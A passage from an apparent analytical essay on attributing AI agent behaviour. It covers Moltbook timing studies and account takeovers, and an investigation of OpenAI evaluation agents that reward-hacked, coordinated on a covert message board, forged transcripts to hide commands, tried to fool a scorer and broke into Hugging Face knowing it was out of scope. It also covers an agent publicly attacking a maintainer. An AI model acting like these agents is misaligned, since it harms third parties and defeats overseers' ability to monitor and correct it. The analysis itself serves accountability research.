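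Agents that joined after the restart have no such gap in their record. Most of the agents that posted in the first six hours had presumably joined before it, so the gap would make them look irregular even if nobody had prompted them.

The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of which agents returned first after the shutdown. In the main account, human-operated agents returned first because autonomous agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage and log in again. A separate analysis of short time windows found that autonomous agents made up 47.9% of the agents it could classify from 3 to 6 February, up from 9.2% before the shutdown. Li says this is because heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before the human operators came back. Both measurements could be right, since the first covers only six hours and the second covers four days, but the explanations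 contradict each other. Li counts both results as support for the method, so it is hard to tell what result would have counted against it.

The window analysis also shows how much the label depends on how long the agents are observed. The autonomous share was 39.3% from 7 to 10 February but 15.3% over the whole fortnight. Li acknowledges that agents that look regular over a few days often look irregular over longer periods.

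The shutdown may not have been complete. Li dates it from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours, not 44. The start date may be a slip, since starting on 1 February would make it 44 and one passage does give that date. But with either start date, the outage includes all of 2 February, and several of the datasets that Feng and colleagues combined for *MoltNet* cover that day. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity on it, and Li's own data include 101 comments that four busy accounts made then. If much of the site was running, the natural experiment is weaker than it seems, because fewer agents had an interruption to recover from.

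Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. Li also acknowledges a more lasting problem, the lack of ground truth. Without a set of posts already known to be prompted or unprompted, researchers can't measure how often the label is wrong.

How much weight the label deserves depends on its error rate. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of hand-prompted accounts and 60% of unprompted accounts are irregular. For someone who starts with even odds, learning that an account is irregular should raise the estimated chance that it is hand-prompted from 50% to only 60%.

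### What a regular schedule shows

Regular posting suggests that nobody had to prompt each post, so it is evidence of autonomy in execution. But even a perfect measure of timing would give no evidence of who chose the goal or wrote the persona file. An owner could write "you are a prophet of the lobster god, so recruit followers at every visit" and never touch the agent again. The agent would score close to 0 and count as autonomous, although its owner had given it the religion and told it to recruit followers.

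Another owner might type "have a look at the forum if you like" whenever she remembers her agent. Her agent would post irregularly, and the method would correctly detect human involvement, but the agent might have chosen the subject of every post. An observer relying on the labels would conclude that the lobster prophet's ideas were its own and that this agent's ideas were its owner's.

The label also applies to a whole account, while the dispute is usually about one post. Suppose that the agent behind the sourdough church posted every half hour from 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. Those 13 posts would give it a score of 0. If the operator then asked for one more post at 7 p.m., the score would rise to 2.14 and the account would count as human-influenced, even though the extra post would not make the church any more the operator's idea. Neither score would show that a joke in a newsletter may have suggested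 the church.

Li notes that the method detects human influence, not the intent behind it, but some of the conclusions go further. One passage states flatly that the agents did not decide to discuss consciousness and that "a human prompted an agent" to post about it. Li has no record of a prompt and infers one from the first author's irregular timing, the later decline of the theme and an impression of the prose.

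*The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of 61 days of Moltbook data, distinguishes between fully autonomous, human-directed and human-operated agents. It concludes that researchers can't determine which kind a given agent is, because the site doesn't verify this. Timing might help identify some human-operated accounts, but a human-directed agent on a timer can post at exactly the same times as one that chose its own subject.

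Li also uses the labels to estimate how quickly human influence fades as agents reply to each other, and reports a half-life of 0.58 levels of reply for human-seeded threads and 0.72 for autonomous ones. These figures mostly describe text length. In human-seeded threads, the average length fell from 119 words in the opening post to 65 in replies and 16 in replies to replies. In autonomous threads it went from 67 to 68 to 38, and an exponential decline can't fit the initial rise well. Li says the two kinds of thread begin to converge within two turns, but the difference between them narrows from 52 words to 3, then widens to 22. An idea can also survive in a short reply, so a change in length is a poor measure of whether an operator's influence has gone.

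### Counting the people behind the agents

The number of people behind the agents is also evidence. At the end of January, the security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to the public. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

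Zerhoudi and colleagues identified 106,916 Twitter handles linked to agent profiles on Moltbook, and only eight of those handles had more than one agent. From this they conclude that the site had no bot farms and no operators coordinating several agents.

The two counts are compatible because they cover different agents. Agents register before anyone claims them, so a short script could create thousands that nobody ever claimed. The figure of 88 is the number of registrations divided by the number of owners, so it doesn't mean that a typical owner had 88 agents. Most registered agents also did nothing in public. Li found that 55,932 had posted or commented by 10 February, less than 4% of 1.5 million. The ratio is therefore good evidence that Moltbook's membership figures were inflated, but weak evidence about who wrote the posts.

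The one-to-one match is equally weak evidence against bot farms, since one person can open many Twitter accounts. In Li's data, 30.9% of the owners' accounts had no followers. Li also found that 31% of the agents in the early data belonged to groups of three or more with the same base name. One group had 167 agents named coalition_node, a name that so many people are unlikely to have chosen independently. A shared name doesn't prove a shared owner, though, and the 125 agents named after GPT may well have belonged to unrelated people.

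### People posting as agents

There is more direct evidence that people could write the posts themselves. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, posted as if he were an agent by copying the commands from the agents' instructions.

404 Media, a technology news site, reported that the open database also let anyone take control of other people's agents and post whatever they wanted through them. Jameson O'Reilly, a security researcher, had found the flaw independently of Wiz. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media confirmed that the agents' secret keys were accessible and tested the flaw with O'Reilly's permission. Wiz also edited existing posts, so the archived text of a post from those days may not be what the agent wrote.

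Moltbook closed the last of these holes at 01:00 UTC on 1 February. The earliest posts that Li found on consciousness, cryptocurrency, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans date from 28 to 30 January, when the database was presumably still open, so someone other than the account's own agent or owner may have been responsible for them. According to Gal Nagli, who investigated the database for Wiz, there is no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one (Fortune, 2026).

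These findings show that a person could have written almost any early post, but not that a person probably wrote a given one. None of the reports identifies a viral post that somebody published through the open database. An investigator would be mistaken to suspect every post because people could have written it, or to believe them all because agents could have.

Tracing individual posts is more informative. Li recounts that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, investigated several of the most widely shared screenshots. He traced some to human marketing accounts, and others showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. The screenshots of nonexistent posts are not evidence of emergent behaviour. Posts from the marketing accounts are harder to attribute, because an owner with a product to sell has a motive to dictate posts but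 may equally have let the agent write them.

### Coordination and concentration

Timing is better evidence that several accounts belong together than that a person prompted one of them. Li found that four accounts (EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone) had written 131,399 comments, nearly a third of all those collected up to 5 February. Almost all of them date from 5 February itself. Two or more of the accounts commented on the same post 877 times, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

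Independent owners would be very unlikely to produce such small gaps so often, so the accounts probably ran on a common script. Li's claim that they had a single operator is less certain, because their comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents. *When Agents Talk* also documents coordinated campaigns on Moltbook that could produce thousands of posts in minutes. Such campaigns can be both "autonomous" and "human-influenced", because the software posts without help while apparently carrying out somebody's plan to flood the forum.

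Investigators can also check how many accounts are behind an apparent trend. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, Cha and Kim (2026) used a language model to code 1,706 posts from 15 days in April and May, studying how agents presented themselves as a group with shared interests, threats or rights. News about law and regulation seemed to prompt such claims, which could easily be mistaken for a political awakening. Only 26 of the 227 accounts in the analysis made any strong claim, the two most prolific made 44% of them, and a single account wrote 46% of those about legal news.

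The coding is rough, since a second model confirmed only 19 of the 50 strong claims in a sample. The concentration still matters for attribution, because it narrows the question from thousands of agents to a handful of accounts and their owners. It doesn't explain why those accounts write as they do. Cha and Kim compare them to the organisers who define a social movement's grievances, but they admit that prompts or training could produce the same pattern, and call the explanations "observationally equivalent" in their data.

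### Whether the ambiguity can be reduced

The Network Contagion Research Institute, which studies how harmful content spreads online, reached a similar view early on. According to Li, it examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and called attribution between humans and AI "fundamentally ambiguous". Li objects that the institute treated the difficulty of attribution as a conclusion.

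The institute's verdict has proved a better description of the public record than Li's percentages. But some cases are less ambiguous than others. A phrase copied from the platform's instructions, or four accounts posting seconds apart, can support a fairly confident answer to a narrow question.

An experiment could measure how accurately analysts infer human prompting from public traces. Volunteers could run a few hundred agents on a forum, some posting dictated text, some following a detailed persona file and some using the default file. Analysts would receive only the posts, times and profiles, without being told how each agent was prompted. The results would provide the missing error rates, though only for the models, schedules and forum in the experiment. Li also recommends controlled experiments with known prompting.

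Wilson and colleagues ran 13 timer-driven agents on Moltbook, which already provide a small labelled sample. If enough of these agents posted five times, anyone with the timestamps could calculate their coefficients. A coefficient above 1.0 would wrongly suggest live prompting. A coefficient below 0.5 would correctly indicate a timer, but the nine-word agent's brevity would still come from the people who wrote its persona file.

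## Reconstructing an incident from logs

Someone who holds an agent's logs can read its instructions and actions instead of guessing from the time between its posts. The fullest published example is the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and source code, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to.

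On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the attack. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which uses OpenAI's records to trace what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control.

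An investigator can work through records like these in five steps.

1. Fix the given goal from the exact instructions, since later descriptions of them may leave things out.
2. Date each derived goal by finding the earliest point at which an agent acted on it.
3. Find who first proposed it, and whether the agents that took it up later had read the proposal.
4. Check whether the agents recognised a limit, for example by writing that an action was outside the task before taking it.
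5. Check which people knew what, and when.

The instructions come first because without them nobody can tell which goals the agents were given and which they derived themselves. The last step matters because staff who see a behaviour and let it continue help cause it, even if they never asked for it.

### The records and who read them

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, working with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. The transcripts included the agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected and which covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and added 1,196 more transcripts, some of them duplicates. To check whether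 the final set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. They found the exact action that posted 93 of them and a likely author for six more, so few of the agents active on the board that week can be missing.

The scope is a more serious limit. OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dates from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the models' training, the company's response or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI is the main source on all three. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. The investigators wrote that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

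The agents developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain such forgeries. The forgeries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. A skilful forgery would be harder to find, and their search missed at least one case they knew about. The message board helps because it is a separate record that an agent would also have had to alter.

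There was far too much text for three people to read, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. The same model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious change an innocent label. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Messages that a person can look up are therefore stronger evidence than the model's counts of the agents' motives.

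### The given goal

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, the agent was to use only that flaw and would fail if it used another approach. Breaking into another company was therefore well outside the limits of the assigned goal.

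Many tasks were impossible to complete as set. The benchmark's creators estimated the share at 30% to 40%, as mentioned earlier, while OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. The 22% may include tasks that are only very hard. It may also leave out impossible tasks, because OpenAI's grader checked only the flag and would have counted a task as solved even if the model obtained the flag by a forbidden route.

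Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 against 0.07/700). This link is plausible because an agent that can do its task has little reason to look for help. But hard tasks also keep agents running longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board. The impossible tasks and the generous budgets probably together led agents to use the board, and these figures can't separate their effects.

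### Dating the derived goals

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they shared an internal store of software packages, and some found they could leave each other notes in it. On 8 July an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the large majority never used the store to communicate.

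| Derived goal | First known appearance in the July run (UTC) | Precedent during training |
|---|---|---|
| Get help from other agents | PHASEONE10841 on the main board, about 23:00 on 8 July; others on a smaller board some five hours earlier | A note asking for a missing file, 12 May |
| Get the flag by a shortcut | An agent called c03220, within an hour of the main board's first message | Agents rewarded for copying answers |
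| Make a shortcut look legitimate | A second agent with PHASEONE10841's task, organising others from the morning of 9 July | Not established |
| Get at restricted data on Hugging Face | PHASEONE10841, about 08:00 on 9 July | An agent using somebody's exposed login to look for a file there, 13 May |

Even the first entry in a timeline depends on which event counts as the beginning. OpenAI dates the first message to 16:01 on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues date it seven hours later, and they also found that PHASEONE10841 asked for help seven hours after discovering that it could write to the store. OpenAI's time is therefore probably that of a test entry, made before the agent had thought of contacting anyone.

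The right-hand column shows how much the answer depends on where the records start. In the July transcripts, PHASEONE10841 appears to have invented the main board. OpenAI's older records contain an agent's note from 12 May with the same purpose, and other agents soon built a message board around such notes. PHASEONE10841 could not have read them in July, because OpenAI had wiped the store on 6 July. But its model had been in training while the earlier board existed, so the agent may have repeated something the model learned then.

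The third goal grew out of a mistaken belief, which the agents got from the benchmark's paper, that a scorer would read their transcripts. An agent could have earned full marks by submitting a flag from the shortcut, but the agents instead looked for ways to fool the scorer and for information about how it worked. Their reason for concealment thus came from a text written by people, though those people had not asked them to conceal anything.

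Hugging Face became a target during this search. PHASEONE10841 posted on the board about a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might hold useful records. The next day another agent, probably on a third agent's assignment, found working logins, and early on 11 July it obtained internal data. A fourth, JAN183411, gained deeper access that afternoon and directed much of what followed. No single agent can reasonably be called the author of the attack. The agent that took over PHASEONE10841's work was not one of the main coordinators, even though it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

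An agent's own account of where an idea came from can be wrong. PHASEONE10841 wrote that many agents had discovered messaging simultaneously, apparently without realising that its own post had prompted many of them. The investigators therefore traced which messages each agent had read, which let them distinguish copying from independent invention. On 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used, and another had the same idea about five hours later, apparently without having seen the first. A later agent inspected somebody else's mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention, which is clear evidence of copying.

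### Adopting other agents' goals

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the agents' behaviour: reward hacking (getting credit by an unintended route), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and adopting goals from one another. In OpenAI's example of the last pattern, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to do so. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

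The attack spread through the board. Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. About 20% of them were taking part when an agent confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's internal files, and the share then rose to more than 90%. In all, about 700 agents joined the attack.

These figures don't show whether the agents took on a new goal or only learned of a new way to pursue one they already had. The investigators had a model tag the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each.

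| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nobody checked these tags in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined for reasons they already had, and direct orders mattered less than OpenAI's example might suggest.

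The agent that had taken over PHASEONE10841's work, for example, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own task. It seems to have lost interest when others found no connection, which suggests that the attack was only a means of completing that task. This evidence is thin because the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards. Activity also fell generally on 12 July, but many agents had stopped running at about 01:30 that morning, probably because an outside process ended them.

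The experiments that agents ran at the risk of failing their own tasks are better evidence of adopted goals. Some agents volunteered for tests that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others information about the scorer. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for such a test, then agreed after others urged it to. It had reasoned that its own chance of passing might already be close to zero, so it was giving up less than it seems. The agent that first proposed one kind of test planned to run it, but deleted its own version minutes before submitting because the risk to its task was too high. It had access to the same board as the agents that put the group first.

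### Whether the agents recognised a limit

Wijk and colleagues examined a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended. They found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and decided to continue because "task impossible, peers doing it". These transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) report in late July that the AI didn't know it was hacking and was "just completing a task".

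A few agents held back. One described the activity as malicious and took no part in it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using its access. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first complied. The agents could therefore limit themselves and each other, but they seldom let those limits stop the attack.

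The agents could also have told somebody. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none tried. One observed that it had no user to notify, and another that reporting exposed logins wasn't its task.

A model's written reasoning is an incomplete account of what produces its actions. It is better evidence than usual here because the agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of disguising their reasoning. It is also enough to rule out the explanation that these agents had misread the instructions as permission.

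### What people at OpenAI knew

OpenAI's report makes it possible to put the staff's knowledge in order.

| Date | What staff had seen | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not reported |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
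| 5–6 July | An outage, and signs that someone had taken administrator control of the package store | Took the store offline, closed the known routes and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new warning reported | Resumed the security evaluations |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity, then evidence linking it to Hugging Face | Began stopping the runs and informed Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 July did not know about the message board or its significance. But responders had identified a board eight days earlier. An investigator should therefore record which people knew, rather than finding only that "OpenAI knew".

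Nothing in either report suggests that staff watched the attack on Hugging Face and let it run. But staff had seen agents communicate and escape their restrictions before the evaluations resumed. Humans decided to resume them, and without that decision these agents would not have been running on 8 July.

Hugging Face had logs too, but could learn less from them. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and recognised that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know which model the system used. Logs on a victim's servers record what an intruder did there, but usually not what it was instructed to do. The two companies linked their investigations on 20 July, when they found the same logins and outside storage account in both.

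Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. His judgement about the company's intent is compatible with any view of what the agents were doing.

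### OpenAI as operator and as developer

OpenAI both ran the agents and trained their models, and its two roles contributed different things.

The operator chose a benchmark with broken tasks, launched tens of thousands of agents at once and gave some of them enough budget to run for days. It connected the agents to a shared package store and gave them only a brief, generic system prompt. It also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work, to measure the models' full abilities.

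After the incident, OpenAI tested how much some of these choices mattered. Using the system prompt and agent software from its commercial products could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This test is the closest either report comes to a controlled experiment, and it suggests that the operator's settings made a very large difference. But OpenAI calls the results preliminary, and the test changed the prompt and the software together. It may also have used a different model from the one behind most of the attack, which OpenAI shut down on 25 July.

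OpenAI had trained an internal research model, which it never meant to release, to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on this model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. That share doesn't establish that the research model was more likely to attack, because it also depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model.

The training also reinforced behaviour that nobody had intended. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to make a social media post display a particular time but had no tool for setting the time. It took control of the machine to change the post, and OpenAI gives this as an example of the probing that earned rewards. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to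 the research model and found that such probing became more common as training went on. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, but more serious kinds, such as passing data, rose sharply.

Training of this sort makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so it is a plausible cause of what happened in July. OpenAI writes only that it "may have contributed". Measuring the contribution would require training a comparable model without those rewards and running it on the same tasks, and neither report describes such a test. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack suggests that the tendency was not limited to one unusual model.

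Nobody at OpenAI gave the agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face, so the reinforced tendency is best recorded as a trained disposition. Separating the operator's role from the developer's also shows what to repair. An operator can replace the broken tasks and isolate the agents, but only further training can remove the disposition. If another company had run the same model, it would have inherited the disposition without helping to create it.

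### Obedience to a badly set goal, or something more

The Social Europe article discussed earlier takes the view that the agents did as they were told and the task was at fault. The evidence offers some support for this. The agents on the board came overwhelmingly from tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, which OpenAI describes as difficult tasks "without a safe exit". Most of what the agents did, including the attack, was an attempt to get a passing score.

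The instructions restricted the agents to one flaw in one target, so an agent with an impossible task could have obeyed them only by failing. The attack counts as obedience if the goal was a passing score, which is what training rewards, but not if the goal was the task as written. Even the goal of a passing score doesn't easily explain why some agents ruined their own chances to help strangers.

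The agents could have behaved this way without goals of their own. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messaging arose because the models had learned to work together through an official collaboration tool and carried the habit over. A researcher at the company told the investigators that training in collaboration might also explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions. If so, the badly set goal would explain why the agents started looking for a way round the task, while training and contact with other agents would explain much of how far they went. This seems the most likely account, though it relies heavily on OpenAI's description of training that no outsider has examined.

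A rerun could test whether the agents were only obeying a badly set goal. Some agents would receive the same impossible tasks, along with a way to report that a task can't be done without lowering their score. If nearly all of them used it and stayed out of other systems, the badly set goal would account for most of the incident. If many still looked for ways into other systems, the obedience reading would be hard to defend. Another group with no means of communicating would show how much the board contributed. Agents in training had used other people's Hugging Face logins as early as May, so isolation might reduce the scale of such attacks without ending the attempts.

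### Two cases with a different division of labour

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage against about thirty organisations. People chose the targets, and Anthropic estimated that the AI then did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. The first step of the procedure settles most of this case, because the operators gave the agents the goal of breaking into those organisations. The agents had a great deal of autonomy in how they pursued that goal but very little in choosing it. The fourth step is harder to apply because the operators had presented the work as legitimate security testing, so Claude's cooperation is weak evidence that it recognised a limit and ignored it. OpenAI's agents also did nearly all the work of their attack, but they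 picked the victim themselves and wrote that it was out of bounds.

The second case began in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice against AI contributors.

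The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and said the agent's job was to contribute to open-source scientific software. The operator also said they had not asked for the post or read it before it appeared. They released the agent's persona file, which included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down. If this account is true, the attack on Shambaugh was a derived goal, and the persona file probably made it more likely.

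But the operator had an obvious reason to deny asking for the post. A transcript of the session would show whether the idea first appeared in the operator's messages or in the model's output. An investigator should read it alongside a dated copy of the persona file. Even then, only repeated runs with and without the file's line about not backing down could show whether the agent would have written the post anyway.

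## Deciding what the operator answers for

Even if the transcripts showed that the agent MJ Rathbun came up with its attack on Scott Shambaugh unaided, the post would still have insulted him in public, and he could reasonably ask the agent's operator for an apology. Whether the operator owes him one depends partly on what they could have expected and what care they owed to strangers, and no log of the agent's actions contains that information.

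A person can cause something without being responsible for it. The member of the baking group who joked about worshipping the sourdough starter may have made the church more likely, but had no reason to think an agent would read the joke. A person can also be responsible for harm they took no part in, as an employer is when a delivery driver backs into somebody's fence.

Negligence law requires more than causation. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, a negligence plaintiff in that state must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both the actual and the proximate cause of an injury. Actual cause is roughly the counterfactual test, while proximate cause is a judgement about whether the harm is closely enough connected to the breach. Even a perfect set of reruns would not settle duty, breach or proximate cause.

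### Agents as instruments

The simplest position is that an agent is a tool and people remain responsible for what it does. The author of the Social Europe article on the Hugging Face attack takes this view, arguing that these systems can't originate goals, so responsibility always lies with whoever set the goals and the conditions they run under. The author adds that crediting the systems with agency lets their makers and operators shift the blame onto the systems.

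That last point is a reason to worry about how companies would use the idea of machine agency, but it isn't evidence that the idea is false. The worry is also justified only if blaming the agent would reduce the operator's blame. But someone who hires a known arsonist as a night watchman shares responsibility for any fire the arsonist sets, however freely the arsonist acts.

In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) reaches the same conclusion without relying on where goals come from. He treats responsibility as a position within a human practice. When a person makes a claim or a promise, others can challenge it, punish her for breaking it and stop trusting her, and she bears the consequences. A language model produces text that people take up and judge, but it holds no such position, however capable it becomes. An advantage of this view is that it can accept derived goals, since an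 agent may have chosen to found a church and still not be the kind of thing that can answer for doing so. But Fenoglio acknowledges that no observation of an agent's behaviour could count against the view, and he leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

Saying that "a human is responsible" doesn't identify the human, who may have had very little to decide. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) describes military agents that combine data from many sensors. A commander might tell such an agent that a hostage is on one of several trucks and ask it to find out which. The agent then decides which sensors to use, which of two conflicting reports to rely on and when it has enough evidence. The commander still approves the result, but the agent has already made most of the judgements that the approval was meant to check.

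Davidovic concludes that militaries can't justifiably use some of these agents in lethal settings at all, not that the agent is to blame. If she is right that the officer's approval is worth little, the people who chose to deploy the agent bear more responsibility than the officer who approved its answer. The same applies in a small way to an owner who gets 60 requests for permission a day and clicks "yes" to all of them.

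### When nobody could have predicted the outcome

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias challenged the assumption that some human always answers for what a machine does. People are normally responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. Matthias argued that this condition fails for machines that keep learning while in use, because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do once it has learned from its surroundings. He concluded that nobody is responsible, since blaming either of them would be unjust and blaming the machine makes no sense. In his view, society must either give up such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

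An agent with memory files is a reasonable modern example, because after a month on a forum its notes may lead it to do things that neither the developer nor the owner had in mind.

The obvious reply to Matthias is that whoever chooses to run an unpredictable machine can foresee that doing so is risky. A woman who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't say which child it will bite, but she is responsible for the bite. The reply is particularly strong for language-model agents because a developer can run the same agent hundreds of times before release and count what goes wrong. If it insults somebody in 2% of test runs, the developer should expect more insults after release, even though nobody can predict which runs will produce them.

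This narrows the responsibility gap that Matthias describes. An operator might test carefully, set sensible limits and still face a kind of harm that nobody had seen before. Making that operator pay could be fair, since they benefit from the agent and can buy insurance, but blaming them would be unfair. In some cases, then, there seems to be a real gap in who can be blamed, but compensation rules can settle who pays.

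Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions for avoiding the gap in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which discusses weapons and self-driving cars. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The *tracing* condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understood both what it could do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

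The sourdough agent fails the first condition. The operator wanted more people to bake with, and an agent that responded to that reason would have changed course when only other agents joined. The operator may fail the second, because she spent two minutes on the set-up questions and had little idea what her agent could do.

The tracking condition leaves it unclear whose reasons an agent on a forum should track, since an agent that serves its owner's reasons perfectly may frustrate everybody else's. The tracing condition fails if no single person understood enough, which can happen in large organisations where knowledge is spread out, as it was at OpenAI before the attack. That failure is a good reason to say that control was inadequate, but it doesn't identify who answers for it, and it would be perverse if a company could escape responsibility by keeping its staff ill-informed. The two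 conditions work better as requirements to meet before a launch than as a way to assign responsibility after an accident.

### Delegation and the refusals that go missing

Under long-established legal rules, an employer generally answers for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Similarly, a principal, meaning a person for whom someone else acts, is generally bound by what that other person does within their authority. These rules suit AI agents because they don't require the operator to have foreseen each step. They also limit liability, since an employer wouldn't normally answer for a burglary that a delivery driver commits on a day off.

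In The New Indian Express, the technology executive Ramarao Kanneganti distinguishes giving an agent information from giving it authority. An agent that drafts an email needs only information, while one that sends it has authority. He also says that people can delegate work to AI but not responsibility.

The comparison with employment is weakest where it relies on the employee being a person. An employer's liability for an employee usually depends on a wrong that the employee committed, but an AI agent is not a wrongdoer in law. An employee can also refuse to do wrong, and employers rely on this more than they may notice. A bookkeeper who won't falsify the accounts protects the firm as well as its creditors.

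In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured how people and machines behave when people delegate tasks to machines. In their first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for every point reported. Honest reports would have earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time would have earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while the others delegated the reporting to a simple program through one of three interfaces.

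| Who reported | What the participant had to do | Participants who chose honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | About 95% |
| A program following rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Pick one of three sets of past reports, from honest to all sixes | About 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

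In a second study, 801 participants could report the rolls themselves or delegate. About half delegated, and the pattern among them was nearly the same.

The researchers think that people find it morally easier to cheat through vaguer interfaces. Someone who writes a rule has to state that a two should become a six, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine without mentioning lying.

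The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so random settings would have counted as honest 14% of the time, close to the observed 15%. Some people who chose the middle may have wanted a compromise without realising that it meant false reports. Random settings probably don't explain the whole result, because the example and goal interfaces also made full cheating more common relative to partial cheating, and a random choice would reach the far end of the dial only one time in seven.

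Most operators instruct their agents in words. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own description. This is close to the figure for explicit rules and far below the 85% for the dial. In the die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. In a second task, people could underreport income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They told machines to declare slightly less of their income than they told humans to (82.9% against 85.0%).

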